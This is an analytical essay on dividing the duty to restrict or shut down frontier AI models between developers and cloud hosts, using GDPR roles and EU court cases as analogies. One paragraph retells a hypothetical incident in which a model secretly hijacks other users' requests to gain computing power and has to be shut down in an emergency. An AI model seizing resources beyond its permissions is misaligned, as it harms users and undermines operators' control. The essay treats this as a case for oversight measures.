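# Allocating Safety Obligations Between AI Model Developers and Cloud Hosts

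## Roles under the GDPR and ways to suspend a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The company that trains one often does not own the computers it runs on. The developer trains the model and decides whether and on what terms to offer it. The cloud host owns the data centres, rents out computing power, and in many cases also sells access to the model through its own service. If a model had to stop immediately, for example because it was helping someone make a weapon, it is not obvious which company would be obliged to stop it or which would be able to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this question in June 2026, when it suspended two of them under an order.

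European data protection law has dealt with a related problem since 1995. Companies routinely pass the personal data they collect to suppliers, so the law must establish who is accountable when something goes wrong. It gives each party a role with specific duties and requires a contract between them. Whether the same approach could settle who must be able to suspend a model depends on what can be switched off, who can switch off each part, and how the data protection roles work in detail.

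### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To answer a question, specialised chips load the weights into memory and calculate a reply. Engineers call this inference, as distinct from training, the much longer calculation that produces the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without asking anyone else.

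Customers rarely handle a model's weights directly. An insurance company using a model to sort claims, for example, sends each claim over the internet to an interface (an API) and receives an answer. Each request includes an access key, a secret code that identifies the account, so the service can check that the customer may use the model and bill for it.

Suspension depends heavily on who issues that key. A developer that sells access directly issues the keys itself, and a host that only rents it machines sees little of who is asking the model what. When a cloud company sells access through its own platform, customers can sign in with their cloud accounts, the cloud company issues the keys, and a copy of the weights usually sits in its data centres. The same model can be sold both ways at once, and on several clouds.

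### From one account to the weights

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains an early list of ways to restrict a model already in use. It takes the idea of a prepared response plan from cybersecurity and sorts a developer's options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. Shutdown varies in severity. A developer can pull the model from the market, cut the power to the machines that host it, destroy the model and everything associated with it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve.

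A company can combine these options. In one of the report's hypothetical cases, a company caps the number of prompts per hour for everyone except customers it has cleared in advance, such as emergency services. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats the same measures as a spectrum and adds that they depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging, since a company cannot respond to problems it has not detected.

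To help divide the work between developer and host, the table lists the measures from narrowest to widest and shows who typically controls each one. Contracts or technical arrangements can change any entry. The table includes stopping a training run, which is not in the 2023 list because that list concerns deployed models.

| Measure | What the developer can do | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
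| Block one account | Cancels the key, on its own service | Closes the account, on its own platform |
| Limit a feature | Retrains the model, changes its filters, shortens the inputs it accepts, removes its tools | Caps traffic or filters text on its own platform, but does not normally alter the model |
| Withdraw the model from one cloud | Ends the host's licence, or switches off its own deployment there | Removes the model from its catalogue, or ends the developer's rental |
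| Stop all inference | Closes its own service and tells every host to do the same | Stops only the copies in its own data centres |
| Stop training | Halts the run | Cuts off the machines it has rented out for the run |
| Delete the weights | Deletes its own copies and relies on contracts for the rest | Deletes the copies on its own machines |

A host has less precise ways to suspend a model than its developer does. In an appendix on cloud companies, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host may share the developer's power to remove a model from use, depending on its legal and technical permissions, but that only the developer can restrict certain features. A host that distrusts a model's answers about viruses may therefore have to choose between an imperfect filter and removing the model for every customer on its platform, including an insurer that uses it for claims.

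Broader measures also require more parties to act. A developer that runs its own service and has licensed its model to three clouds needs all four services to shut down before inference stops. The 2023 list includes cutting power to the building among many options for developers, but a developer may not own the building. O'Brien and colleagues recognized this difficulty and advised developers to stipulate that any partner holding the weights must comply with the developer's decision to restrict or withdraw the model. They did not know whether regulation could require such control and called the question a high priority for research.

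In one of their scenarios, about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions shortly after one in the morning, and within another hour the figure is about 30%. An automatic limit closes the service to all but a few essential users. By five the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the playbook and begins an emergency shutdown without further authorisation. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself had been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. Compute providers appear only once, when the team alerts them. An alert is enough when the developer controls the interface. If a cloud company had been selling the same model on its own platform, the team would have had to instruct the company to shut it down, and the company would have needed a duty to comply.

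Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before others had built much on either. For models in wider use, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers state in their contracts that they may restrict or withdraw a model, agree on fallback systems with safety-critical customers, and include exceptions in any uptime guarantee so that they are not pressured to restore a dangerous model.

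None of this works well once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, likewise describes open release as irreversible in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation on how to allocate responsibility among the companies involved in generative AI. A host can still find and stop a public or stolen model on its own machines, and may be the only party able to identify who put it there, but it cannot stop someone from running the model on their own chips.

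The 2023 list is a good inventory, but it does not settle who must act and leaves the division of authority for later research. Data protection law starts with that division.

### Controller, processor and joint controller

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to the processing of personal data, which covers almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people, even storing it. Under Article 4(7), a controller is whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing. Under Article 4(8), a processor is a body that processes personal data on a controller's behalf.

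When a shop hires a payroll company, the shop is the controller because it wants to pay its staff and decides who gets how much and when. The payroll company is a processor because it works out the payslips for the shop. These roles apply to particular operations, so a company can hold both. The payroll company, for example, is the controller of its own employees' data. The bank that carries out the payments is also a controller, because it decides for itself which data it needs and how long to keep them.

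Most suppliers make some decisions themselves, so the law must distinguish the decisions that make a company a controller from those that do not. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, draws this line in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). Only the controller may decide the purpose of the processing and its "essential means": which data are processed, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. A processor may decide the "non-essential means", such as the choice of software or the detail of security measures. The payroll company can therefore choose its own software and decide which of its clerks open the shop's files, but it cannot decide to keep the payslips for twenty years or show them to an insurer.

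The roles depend on the facts. If the payroll company actually decides why and how to use the data, it is a controller even if the contract calls it a processor. The Board explains that parties could otherwise allocate responsibility as they saw fit. The contract is still useful evidence, and regulators can follow its description where nobody has reason to doubt it. The lack of a contract does not change the roles, but it is itself an infringement.

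The shop is a controller even if it could not negotiate the supplier's terms, because it chose to use the service for its own purposes. By accepting the terms, it accepts full responsibility for compliance. Many suppliers offer one standard contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and the Board gives the example of a large cloud storage company whose customers can change almost nothing. The main drawback for anyone copying this scheme may be that it can place the duty on the party with less practical control over the service.

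Article 26 makes two parties joint controllers when they decide together why and how to process personal data. If the shop and the payroll company set up a survey of local wages, agree which salaries go into it, and each use the results for their own business, they are joint controllers of the survey, but their roles in the ordinary payroll do not change. Being paid for a service does not count as a purpose of one's own. Separate decisions can also make two parties joint controllers if the decisions complement each other and the processing could not happen without both. The EU's Court of Justice developed this reading in cases such as one about Facebook fan pages.

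Joint controllers must agree transparently on who does what, especially who answers people's requests and who gives them the information the law requires. They must make the essence of the arrangement available to the people concerned. The GDPR does not prescribe its form, though the Board recommends a binding contract. The controllers need not share the duties equally, and the Board advises them to consider who is competent and in a position to fulfil each duty effectively. The split does not bind outsiders, so an employee whose salary appeared in the survey may turn to either company.

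The UK GDPR uses the same three roles, and the ICO observes that AI developers and the organisations that deploy their models do not always fit neatly into the roles of controller and processor. When a developer adapts its model with a customer's data and then runs it for that customer on its own cloud, the ICO considers the developer a processor if the customer has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions, and a joint controller if it does not. With closed models, where customers see little of the training data or the design, the ICO expects joint control to be the more likely result. The ICO published these as emerging views for consultation.

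### What the contract must contain

Article 28(3) requires a binding contract, or another legal act with the same effect, between controller and processor. It has to describe the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the type of personal data, the people concerned, and the controller's rights and obligations. Eight terms are then compulsory. For the shop and its supplier they come to this:

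- (a) The payroll company uses the staff data only on the shop's documented instructions, and this extends to sending data outside the EU. It may depart from them only where EU or national law obliges it to, and it must tell the shop beforehand unless that law forbids it.
- (b) Everyone whom the payroll company allows to handle the data has promised confidentiality or has a legal duty to keep it.
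- (c) The payroll company takes the security measures that Article 32 demands.
- (d) It brings in another supplier, a sub-processor, only with the shop's written authorisation and on the same data protection obligations.
- (e) It helps the shop respond to employees who exercise their rights, for instance by asking for a copy of their data.
- (f) It helps the shop with its own duties on security, breach notices and impact assessments.
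- (g) When the service ends, it deletes or returns the data, as the shop chooses.
- (h) It gives the shop the information needed to prove compliance, and it allows audits and inspections.

The Board expects the contract to show how the parties will meet these terms, not just copy them from the statute. For example, it suggests setting a fixed number of hours within which the supplier must report a breach.

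The rule on sub-processors matters most for cloud services, where a host may be the supplier of a supplier. If the payroll company keeps its files with a cloud host, the shop must have authorised this, either specifically, by naming the host, or generally. Under a specific authorisation, the payroll company can't use a new supplier until the shop approves it. Under a general one, it must actively notify the shop of the change and may go ahead unless the shop objects. In both cases the payroll company stays fully liable to the shop for what the cloud host does with the data. The contracts therefore connect the shop to companies it has never dealt with, and an instruction to stop could be passed along the same chain.

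Instructions can also be unlawful, as when the shop tells the payroll company to send everyone's sick notes to a prospective buyer of the business. Article 28(3) obliges the payroll company to tell the shop immediately if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. The Board recommends that the contract also set out what happens next. It suggests, as one option, a clause letting the processor suspend the instruction until the controller confirms, changes or withdraws it. Another possible clause ends the contract if the controller persists. The power to pause therefore depends on what the parties negotiate, although the warning is compulsory. A suspension clause would be the closest parallel in the GDPR for a host with doubts about a model it runs for somebody else.

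Under Article 28(10), a processor that infringes the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If the payroll company uses the shop's staff list to sell loans, it becomes the controller of the loan marketing and takes on all of a controller's obligations to the employees, including having a legal basis for using their data, which it will probably lack. It remains a processor for the payslips. The rule applies without any change to the contract, so a supplier that has begun to act for itself can't avoid a controller's obligations by calling itself a processor.

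### Who answers when something goes wrong

Article 32 of the GDPR directly requires both controllers and processors to take security measures suited to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Security here includes keeping systems available as well as keeping data confidential, so a payroll company whose computers fail on payday may have breached the same article as one that leaks salaries. A comparable duty on a model's host would weigh against hasty shutdowns.

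Under the GDPR, a company's duty to report a data breach depends on its role. If thieves steal the payslips from the payroll company, Article 33 requires it to tell the shop without undue delay. The shop then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The payroll company may send the notice for the shop if the contract allows it, but the shop remains legally responsible. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours as part of a legislative package, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm Legance, reports that the GDPR part of that package was still contested in May 2026.

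Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets regulators impose a temporary or definitive limitation on processing, including a ban. They can use their corrective powers against a processor as well as a controller, and the choice affects how much processing stops. If a shop uses a payroll company, a ban on the shop's use of the data stops only that shop's payroll, but a ban addressed to the payroll company could stop the payrolls of all its customers in the regulator's territory.

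People who suffer harm can claim compensation under Article 82. The shop is liable for damage that unlawful processing causes. The payroll company is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places specifically on processors, or acted outside or against the shop's lawful instructions. Either company avoids liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Where both are liable for the same damage, an employee can recover the full amount from either without working out which one made the mistake, and the company that paid can claim back the other's share.

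Article 83 sets two tiers of fines. Breaches of the duties on contracts, security and notification carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for breaching the basic principles or people's rights, or for disobeying a regulator's order, including a ban.

A controller remains responsible when it uses a supplier. *Roles and responsibilities of data controllers and data processors* (Belleflamme, 2025), a training course by a lawyer, summarises a December 2023 Court of Justice ruling on a Lithuanian COVID-19 app. Under the ruling, a regulator may fine a controller for what a processor did on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way incompatible with their arrangements. The course also describes the German federal regulator's €45 million fine against Vodafone, of which €15 million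 was for partner agencies that had misused customers' data while selling contracts for the company. The regulator attributed the misuse to inadequate monitoring, since Vodafone had no effective process for selecting, auditing and supervising the agencies.

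## Fan pages and classified adverts: who shares control

Vodafone chose the partner agencies that misused its customers' data, and it could have supervised them. Under the rules on joint control, a company may also have to answer for a far larger business that it cannot supervise. The leading case, *Wirtschaftsakademie*, began as a dispute over whether a company had to deactivate its Facebook fan page.

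### An order to close a Facebook page

The Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein is a non-profit training company backed by chambers of commerce in northern Germany. It advertised its courses on a fan page, a public Facebook page that a business fills with its own content. On 3 November 2011 Schleswig-Holstein's data protection regulator ordered the academy to deactivate the page within six weeks and threatened a penalty of €5,000. The regulator did not order Facebook to do anything.

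The regulator's complaint concerned cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device. Anyone who opened the page received cookies from Facebook, including one with a unique code that stayed active for two years. Facebook could match the codes with its registered users, and it turned the data into anonymous visitor statistics called Insights. *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), describes Insights as a free service on terms that page owners could not negotiate. The regional appeal court, OVG Schleswig (2021), recorded that page owners also could not turn it off or see the data behind the figures. According to the regulator, neither company told visitors that this was happening.

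The academy replied that the regulator was pursuing the wrong company, because the academy had not hired Facebook to process anything and could not influence what Facebook did. Two German courts agreed, in 2013 and 2014. The appeal court added that Facebook could fix the alleged violations easily and much more effectively, so the regulator should not have pursued the academy instead. The regulator appealed again, and in 2016 the Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice who counted as a controller.

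### Control without access to the data

Nobody disputed that Facebook was a controller. On 5 June 2018 the Court of Justice held that the academy was one too, jointly with Facebook's Irish subsidiary. By opening the page, the academy had enabled Facebook to place cookies on visitors' devices, even those of people without a Facebook account. It had also helped to decide why and how Facebook processed the data, because it set parameters such as the target audience. It could ask for figures on visitors' age, sex, occupation and interests, and use them to decide where to hold events or make special offers.

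The academy saw only anonymous totals, but this made no difference because joint controllers need not all have access to the personal data. It also could not avoid its duties by using a platform that somebody else had built. The Court justified this broad reading by the need to protect visitors to such pages more completely.

Part of this reasoning rested on a disputed fact. Facebook told the German courts that the Court of Justice had misunderstood the product, because a page owner's choices had no effect on the processing at issue. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2019) refused to reopen the point because it was bound by the Court of Justice's answer to the question it had referred. It then stated the rule without relying on parameters, saying that a body can be a controller if it gives others the opportunity to process data, even if it takes no part in the processing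 itself. Read literally, this would cover many companies that rent out infrastructure.

### Why the regulator could choose the easier target

The German courts still had to decide whether the regulator could pursue the academy instead of Facebook. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that it could, provided the processing turned out to be seriously unlawful.

When there are several controllers and action against one of them could end the violation, the regulator's choice of which one to address must be proportionate. The court let the regulator consider speed and effectiveness, as the police may when they avert a danger. It may choose the controller whose duty is easy to establish and who has effective means of ending the violation. Facebook did not fit that description in 2011, because talks about technical changes had failed and it was unclear how the group was structured internally, which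 national law applied to Facebook, and whether an order against it could be enforced. The regulator did not have to resolve these questions before acting. The court also accepted the order against the fan page operator as a form of leverage, because Facebook would have to find a lawful solution if it wanted to keep its business model in Germany.

German law at the time normally required a regulator to demand a correction before it banned anything. The court allowed an exception since a demand would have been pointless, because the academy had no contractual or technical means of correcting the page and could only close it. This is hard on the weaker party, as the academy faced the most drastic measure because it had so little control. Countless other pages had the same defect, but this did not help the academy, since a regulator may begin with a single case.

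The regulator could give orders only to parties that had the underlying duty, so it could not choose the academy because it was nearby unless the academy was also a controller.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht sent the case back for findings on which cookies Facebook had set and whether visitors had received proper information or given valid consent. On 25 November 2021 OVG Schleswig dismissed the academy's claim, leaving in place the order the regulator had issued ten years and three weeks earlier.

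### The federal government's page

Other German regulators drew strict conclusions from the 2018 ruling. Lower Saxony's regulator, LfD Niedersachsen, took the view that any doubt about whether the processing is lawful counts against page owners, who are free to do without it. LDA Brandenburg found that the standard addendum on joint control that Facebook offered page owners did not meet the requirements of Article 26. In June 2019 the government of Saxony-Anhalt announced that it would close its page. *German state to shut Facebook page over data privacy worries* (2019) reported the government's complaint that Facebook had done nothing since the ruling to show page operators how it processed the data.

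The largest confrontation came in February 2023, when the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection (BfDI) prohibited the Federal Press Office from running the German government's Facebook page. The BfDI objected, among other things, that visitors had not validly consented to certain cookies. The Press Office had four weeks to comply but said it would leave the page up for the time being, according to Basic Tutorials' *Federal government sticks to Facebook page*. Both the Press Office and Meta sued, although the order was not addressed to Meta.

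The Administrative Court in Cologne annulled the order in a judgment dated 17 July 2025. It held that Meta alone was responsible for the data and that the Press Office did not have to make sure visitors consented, according to heise online's *VG Cologne*. Meta's own action was less successful. The court declared three of Meta's four points inadmissible, according to the BfDI's *Judgment issued in fan pages case* (2025).

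The Cologne judgment is hard to reconcile with the outcome in Schleswig, because two German courts have given opposite answers on what looks to an ordinary visitor like the same kind of page. The cases did differ. The courts in the academy's case had to follow the answer they had received from Luxembourg and applied the law as it stood in 2011, while the Cologne judges were dealing with different parties and a later version of the service. The commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Münster in August 2025. In the BfDI's *Fan page proceedings go into the next round* (2025), she promised to respect the judgment in the meantime and said that only the legislature or a final court ruling could settle the conditions. The Münster court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, fifteen years after the first order.

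### Responsibility for a stage, or for a standard

The Court of Justice has since limited how far joint control extends. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, had embedded Facebook's Like button in its website. When a page loaded, the button sent data about the visitor to Facebook, whether or not the visitor clicked it or had a Facebook account. On 29 July 2019 the Court held that the shop was a joint controller of the collection and transmission of these data, because embedding the button had triggered the transfer. Belleflamme notes that the shop had done this for economic gain. The shop was not a controller of what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no say in that. Its duties to inform visitors and obtain any necessary consent covered only the collection and transmission.

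Both sides in the academy's case tried to use this ruling within weeks. The academy argued that a court must look at each stage of processing separately, which would have freed it from responsibility for what Facebook did later. The regulator read the ruling as support for treating the academy as the original source of the violations that occurred when the page opened. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht rejected the academy's argument as incompatible with the 2018 answer. The two rulings can perhaps be reconciled because the academy received statistics that Facebook had produced from the data, and so shared in the result of the later processing, while the shop got only the publicity that the button brought.

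An organisation can also share control by writing the rules that others follow. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, designed a framework for consent banners. The framework records a visitor's choice to accept or refuse tracking as a string of characters, which websites pass on to advertising companies. The association did not process these data directly, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice found that it was a joint controller with its members. The association had determined the purpose of the processing, which was to promote the sale of advertising space, and the means, through rules its members had to follow.

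The Court again limited responsibility, holding that IAB Europe did not automatically become a controller of whatever members and third parties did with the data next. A court would have to examine each operation. IAB Europe still had substantial duties. According to Belleflamme, a Belgian appeal court upheld its fine in May 2025 for failings that included the lack of a legal basis and of sufficient security measures. IAB Europe had itself pointed out that the fan page ruling offered a strong argument for treating advertisers as joint controllers.

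### The false advert on publi24.ro

All these cases concerned data that companies collected about visitors. *Russmedia*, which the Court of Justice decided on 2 December 2025, concerned something a user had posted, and the defendant was the platform's operator.

Russmedia Digital operates publi24.ro, a Romanian website for classified adverts. On 1 August 2018, someone posted an advert there claiming that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number, used without her consent (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads*, 2025). Russmedia removed the advert within about an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it, and the copies stayed online.

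The woman sued Russmedia and won at first instance. On appeal, a Romanian court cleared the company, finding that it was merely a host and not responsible for the content, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*. She appealed again, and the Court of Appeal in Cluj referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court of Justice found that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advert (CJEU, 2025). Russmedia had not written the text, but users' adverts reach the public only through its marketplace. The company also published them for its own commercial purposes, and its terms reserved the right to copy, alter and distribute them and pass them on to partners. The Court mentioned several ways in which a platform can exert enough influence over the means of processing: setting the parameters for distributing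 an advert to particular audiences, determining its presentation and duration, choosing the headings, or organising the classification. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads each of these as sufficient by itself, in which case very few platforms that sort their users' posts would avoid being controllers.

The operator faced heavier duties because the advert concerned the woman's sex life, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data even when the claim is false. Before publication, an operator must identify adverts containing sensitive data and check whether the person placing the advert is the person it describes. If not, it must refuse the advert unless the person described has given explicit consent or another GDPR exception applies. After publication, as Mondaq notes, it must take effective measures against unlawful copying to other websites. Article 32 requires security suited to the risk,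 so a copy elsewhere would not automatically prove that the operator had failed, but an operator that had never considered the risk of copying would struggle to show that it had complied.

### Why the hosting exemption did not help

Russmedia had a defence that internet companies have relied on since 2000. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for unlawful content if it does not know about it and removes it promptly once it does. EU countries also may not impose a general obligation on such companies to monitor what they store. By these rules, Russmedia's removal of the advert within an hour looks exemplary.

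The Court did not let Russmedia use the e-Commerce Directive's liability exemption to avoid its duties as a controller under the GDPR, because the directive leaves data protection questions to data protection law. The Court also did not regard checks before publication as a forbidden general duty to monitor. The law firm Reed Smith sees a potential shift in practice from responding to complaints to preventing violations before anything goes online. Prompt removal is still necessary, but it no longer excuses an operator that should have refused the advert.

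Lawyers disagree about how new the Russmedia decision is. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) describes a departure from long-standing case law on hosting companies. *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*, by Philip Radlanski of Greenberg Traurig, finds no fundamentally new principles in the decision. Radlanski seems right about the definition of a controller, because if the academy controlled data it never saw, a marketplace that earns money from adverts was an easy case. The bigger change is that a company that would once have called itself a host must now check content before publishing it.

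Commentators also disagree about how far the Russmedia ruling reaches. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment turns on a specific set* urges caution, because the case combined a severe breach of privacy with sensitive data and a particular kind of marketplace. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, expect consequences far beyond classified adverts. The question is already back before the CJEU. On 27 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred a case that a member of the German parliament had brought against Facebook's operator over a meme on the site that attributed to her a sentence she had never said.

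Facebook removed the copies whose addresses she supplied. She wants it to remove every version with the same meaning without her having to find each one. Software can locate similar images, but it cannot reliably tell whether a caption repeats the false quotation or exposes it. *BGH legt EuGH vor* (Beckmann, 2026) reproduces the German court's six questions. One is whether a network that merely stores and displays posts, without having read them, is fully a controller. Others are whether a network loses the hosting exemption by selecting and recommending posts with an algorithm, and whether the exemption covers claims for damages under the GDPR. The answers will show how much of *Russmedia* applies outside online marketplaces.

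### Does joint control spread too widely?

Critics raised concerns about the breadth of joint control as soon as the first rulings appeared. In July 2018 the Court of Justice decided that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller, with its members, of the data they collected while preaching door to door, because it had organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2018) observed that the Court knew it was taking a broad approach and tried to soften the effect by explaining that joint responsibility need not be equal.

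That reassurance has limited practical value because the controller with less influence may still have to pay the full damages, and a regulator can close its page. In the academy's case, Facebook argued that parties with different degrees of responsibility are not usually equally suitable targets for an order, and that proportionality may protect the less responsible party, but the court gave more weight to effectiveness.

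Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised the Court in *Fashion ID*, asked why the internet access provider or even the electricity supplier would not also be a joint controller if making the processing possible were enough. He also worried that if everyone is responsible, in practice nobody will be. The ruling in *Fashion ID* partly addressed this concern by limiting responsibility to particular operations. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's 2019 wording, about giving others an opportunity to process data, has no such limit.

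The case for breadth starts from the way companies build online services. Mahieu, van Hoboken and Asghari point out in *Responsibility for Data Protection in a Networked World* that almost no system that processes personal data stands on its own. Websites use other companies' tools for advertising, analytics and many other purposes. If only the maker of the tool were responsible, a website could bring its visitors to that company, benefit from the result and owe the visitors nothing. Mahieu and colleagues expect that sharing responsibility will give those who integrate outside services a reason to value data protection much more highly. Holding only one party responsible can leave an even wider gap when the person at fault is anonymous. The woman in *Russmedia* could sue the marketplace, but she did not know who had posted the advert.

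Their own research on people's requests for access to their data also shows why the incentive may not be enough. Many organisations did not have a clear idea of where data went, and differences in power made it hard to coordinate. The fan page cases show similar problems. Facebook responded to the 2018 ruling with a contract, but regulators found it inadequate, and Saxony-Anhalt said that it still could not see what Facebook was doing. Orders to page owners put some pressure on Facebook but gave the owners no power over it.

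The broad reading therefore works best when a party can end its own contribution, as the shop could by removing the Like button and Russmedia could by refusing an advert. It works badly when the law expects a party to correct something only its partner can change, as with the academy and Facebook's cookies.

### What follows for the host of a model

A cloud host that sells somebody else's model is more like Russmedia than the academy, because it runs the service through which another party's product reaches people and can take that product down. The academy is most like the customer, which can stop only its own use of the model.

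Whether a host would be a controller under the GDPR depends on what it does with the personal data in its customers' prompts. A host that only rents machines to a developer does none of the things listed in *Russmedia*. A host with its own catalogue does arrange, describe and classify models, but its catalogue entries contain no customer prompts, whereas the adverts Russmedia arranged contained the woman's data. Control becomes more plausible if the host itself decides to keep prompts and for how long, for example to look for abuse, because it is then using the data for its own purpose.

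Some of the reasoning could carry over to a law on suspending models. If a developer is based abroad and does not answer a regulator, while the host has data centres and staff in the regulator's country, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's reasons for accepting the order against the academy would favour an order to the host. The firm limit from the same case would also apply, so a regulator could pick the host for being within reach only if the legislature had first given the host a duty of its own.

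Following *Fashion ID*, that duty would cover the copies the host runs, but not the training of the model or copies on a competitor's machines. A developer could not disclaim responsibility merely because it never sees the traffic on the host's platform. If it writes usage rules that every host must enforce, its position resembles that of IAB Europe. *Russmedia* suggests that a host might have to do more than respond quickly to a warning. It might have to check a model before listing it, as a marketplace would check an advert, and secure the weights to prevent copying, since a takedown on one platform does not remove copies that have already left it.

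But the parallel has limits. The operator of an advert site can read an advert before publishing it and refuse it. A model writes its answer only after a customer asks, so a host can test the model in advance but cannot approve each answer in the same way. The GDPR's roles also apply only where somebody processes personal data. A conversation in which a model helps a user make a pathogen more dangerous may contain none, in which case neither the developer nor the host would be a controller for that conversation.

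Another difficulty is that judges in these cases worked out who was a controller years after the events, by examining who had influenced what. That may be adequate for compensation, but a company urgently deciding whether to stop a model needs to know its duty already. Joint control would not necessarily give it the power to act, either, because Article 26 gives neither controller a right to order the other to stop. The academy could delete its page at any time but could not make Facebook stop setting cookies.

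## Microsoft 365 and school Chromebooks: orders to the customer

The academy in Schleswig-Holstein could not change Facebook's cookies, so all it could do was close its page. A cloud customer seems better placed because it has a contract with the host and the law expects it to instruct the host, but the host usually writes the contract. Data protection regulators have tested how much a customer can do, first with the European Commission's office software and then with laptops in Danish schools.

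### A contract under investigation within five days

EU institutions buy Microsoft 365 under a shared licensing agreement that the Commission negotiates. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how these institutions handle personal data, examined the 2018 agreement and sent them 37 recommendations in March 2020. A new agreement followed on 7 May 2021. The EDPS opened an investigation five days later because it had indications that several of its most serious concerns remained.

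The EDPS applies Regulation 2018/1725, the counterpart of the GDPR for EU institutions, which has the same roles and almost the same contract rules. The Commission was the controller, Microsoft's Irish subsidiary was its processor, and the American parent company was a sub-processor. Microsoft Ireland saw the preliminary findings in January 2023, objected to them in writing and attended the hearing that October. It was not at risk of an order itself, because the EDPS supervises EU institutions, while national regulators supervise private companies.

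### What the contract left open

In its decision of 8 March, the EDPS (2024) found that the contract had to specify the types of personal data that Microsoft would process, but mostly described where in the service the data arose. "Service generated data", for example, meant whatever Microsoft generated or derived by operating an online service. The Commission noted in its impact assessment that Microsoft published no inventory of these data, because Microsoft regarded the design as proprietary and disclosure as a security risk. The Commission understood the data to be logs and could give examples, such as a user's email and IP addresses. But it did not know most of the types, although the logs could reveal in extreme detail what its staff did.

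The contract defined the purposes of processing just as loosely. Microsoft could use data for "ongoing improvement", including improvements to user productivity. The EDPS could not tell whether this meant adding shortcuts to a menu or analysing how much time employees spent in meetings. Microsoft also used artificial intelligence to suggest words as staff typed, which the contract did not mention. The Commission explained in its written reply how it understood the disputed terms, but that did not help because it did not bind Microsoft.

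Under the contract, the Commission's "complete documented instructions" consisted of the agreement, the product documentation and the Commission's own settings. Much of what counted as the Commission's instructions to Microsoft therefore came from Microsoft itself. The EDPS did not object to a processor drafting its own instructions if the controller accepts them, but found these too vague to limit what Microsoft did. Microsoft said that meetings and other communications had made the instructions more specific, but neither it nor the Commission could show how those exchanges had been documented.

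The contract also did not specify which data could go to which recipients in which countries, or why. The Commission had not mapped these transfers before it signed. Foreign law could sometimes prevent Microsoft from telling the Commission that a foreign authority had asked for its data.

Microsoft replied that nobody could reasonably expect a customer to instruct a cloud provider in detail "on how to run its core business". It argued that detailed descriptions would burden both sides and expose security measures, and that general wording was market practice. The EDPS accepted this for the choice of software and the details of security, but not for the types of data or the purposes of processing, and it held that widespread use does not make a practice lawful.

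Microsoft had made its own decisions wherever the Commission left a gap, so the EDPS treated Microsoft as a controller of that processing. It reached the same conclusion about processing for four of Microsoft's own business purposes: billing and account management, pay for staff and partners, internal reporting and business modelling, and financial reporting. The EDPS nevertheless addressed all of its orders to the Commission.

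### An order that needed the host's help

The EDPS gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to suspend all data flows from its use of Microsoft 365 to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors in countries outside the European Economic Area that had no adequacy decision. An adequacy decision is a formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough. The United States had received one in 2023, so data could still go to Microsoft's American parent. The Commission also had to map its transfers and correct the contract by the same date. The EDPS reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it.

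The order bound the Commission as customer, though only Microsoft, as host, could change the service. The Commission could refuse new features, alter its settings or stop using Microsoft 365, but it could not move Microsoft's support engineers to another country or redesign the logs. Microsoft had suggested that the EDPS merely invite the Commission to renegotiate, and the Commission had suggested an audit of Microsoft. The EDPS considered both too weak. It allowed nine months so that the Commission could keep carrying out its public tasks, but noted that the EDPS and numerous other EU bodies managed without the cloud version.

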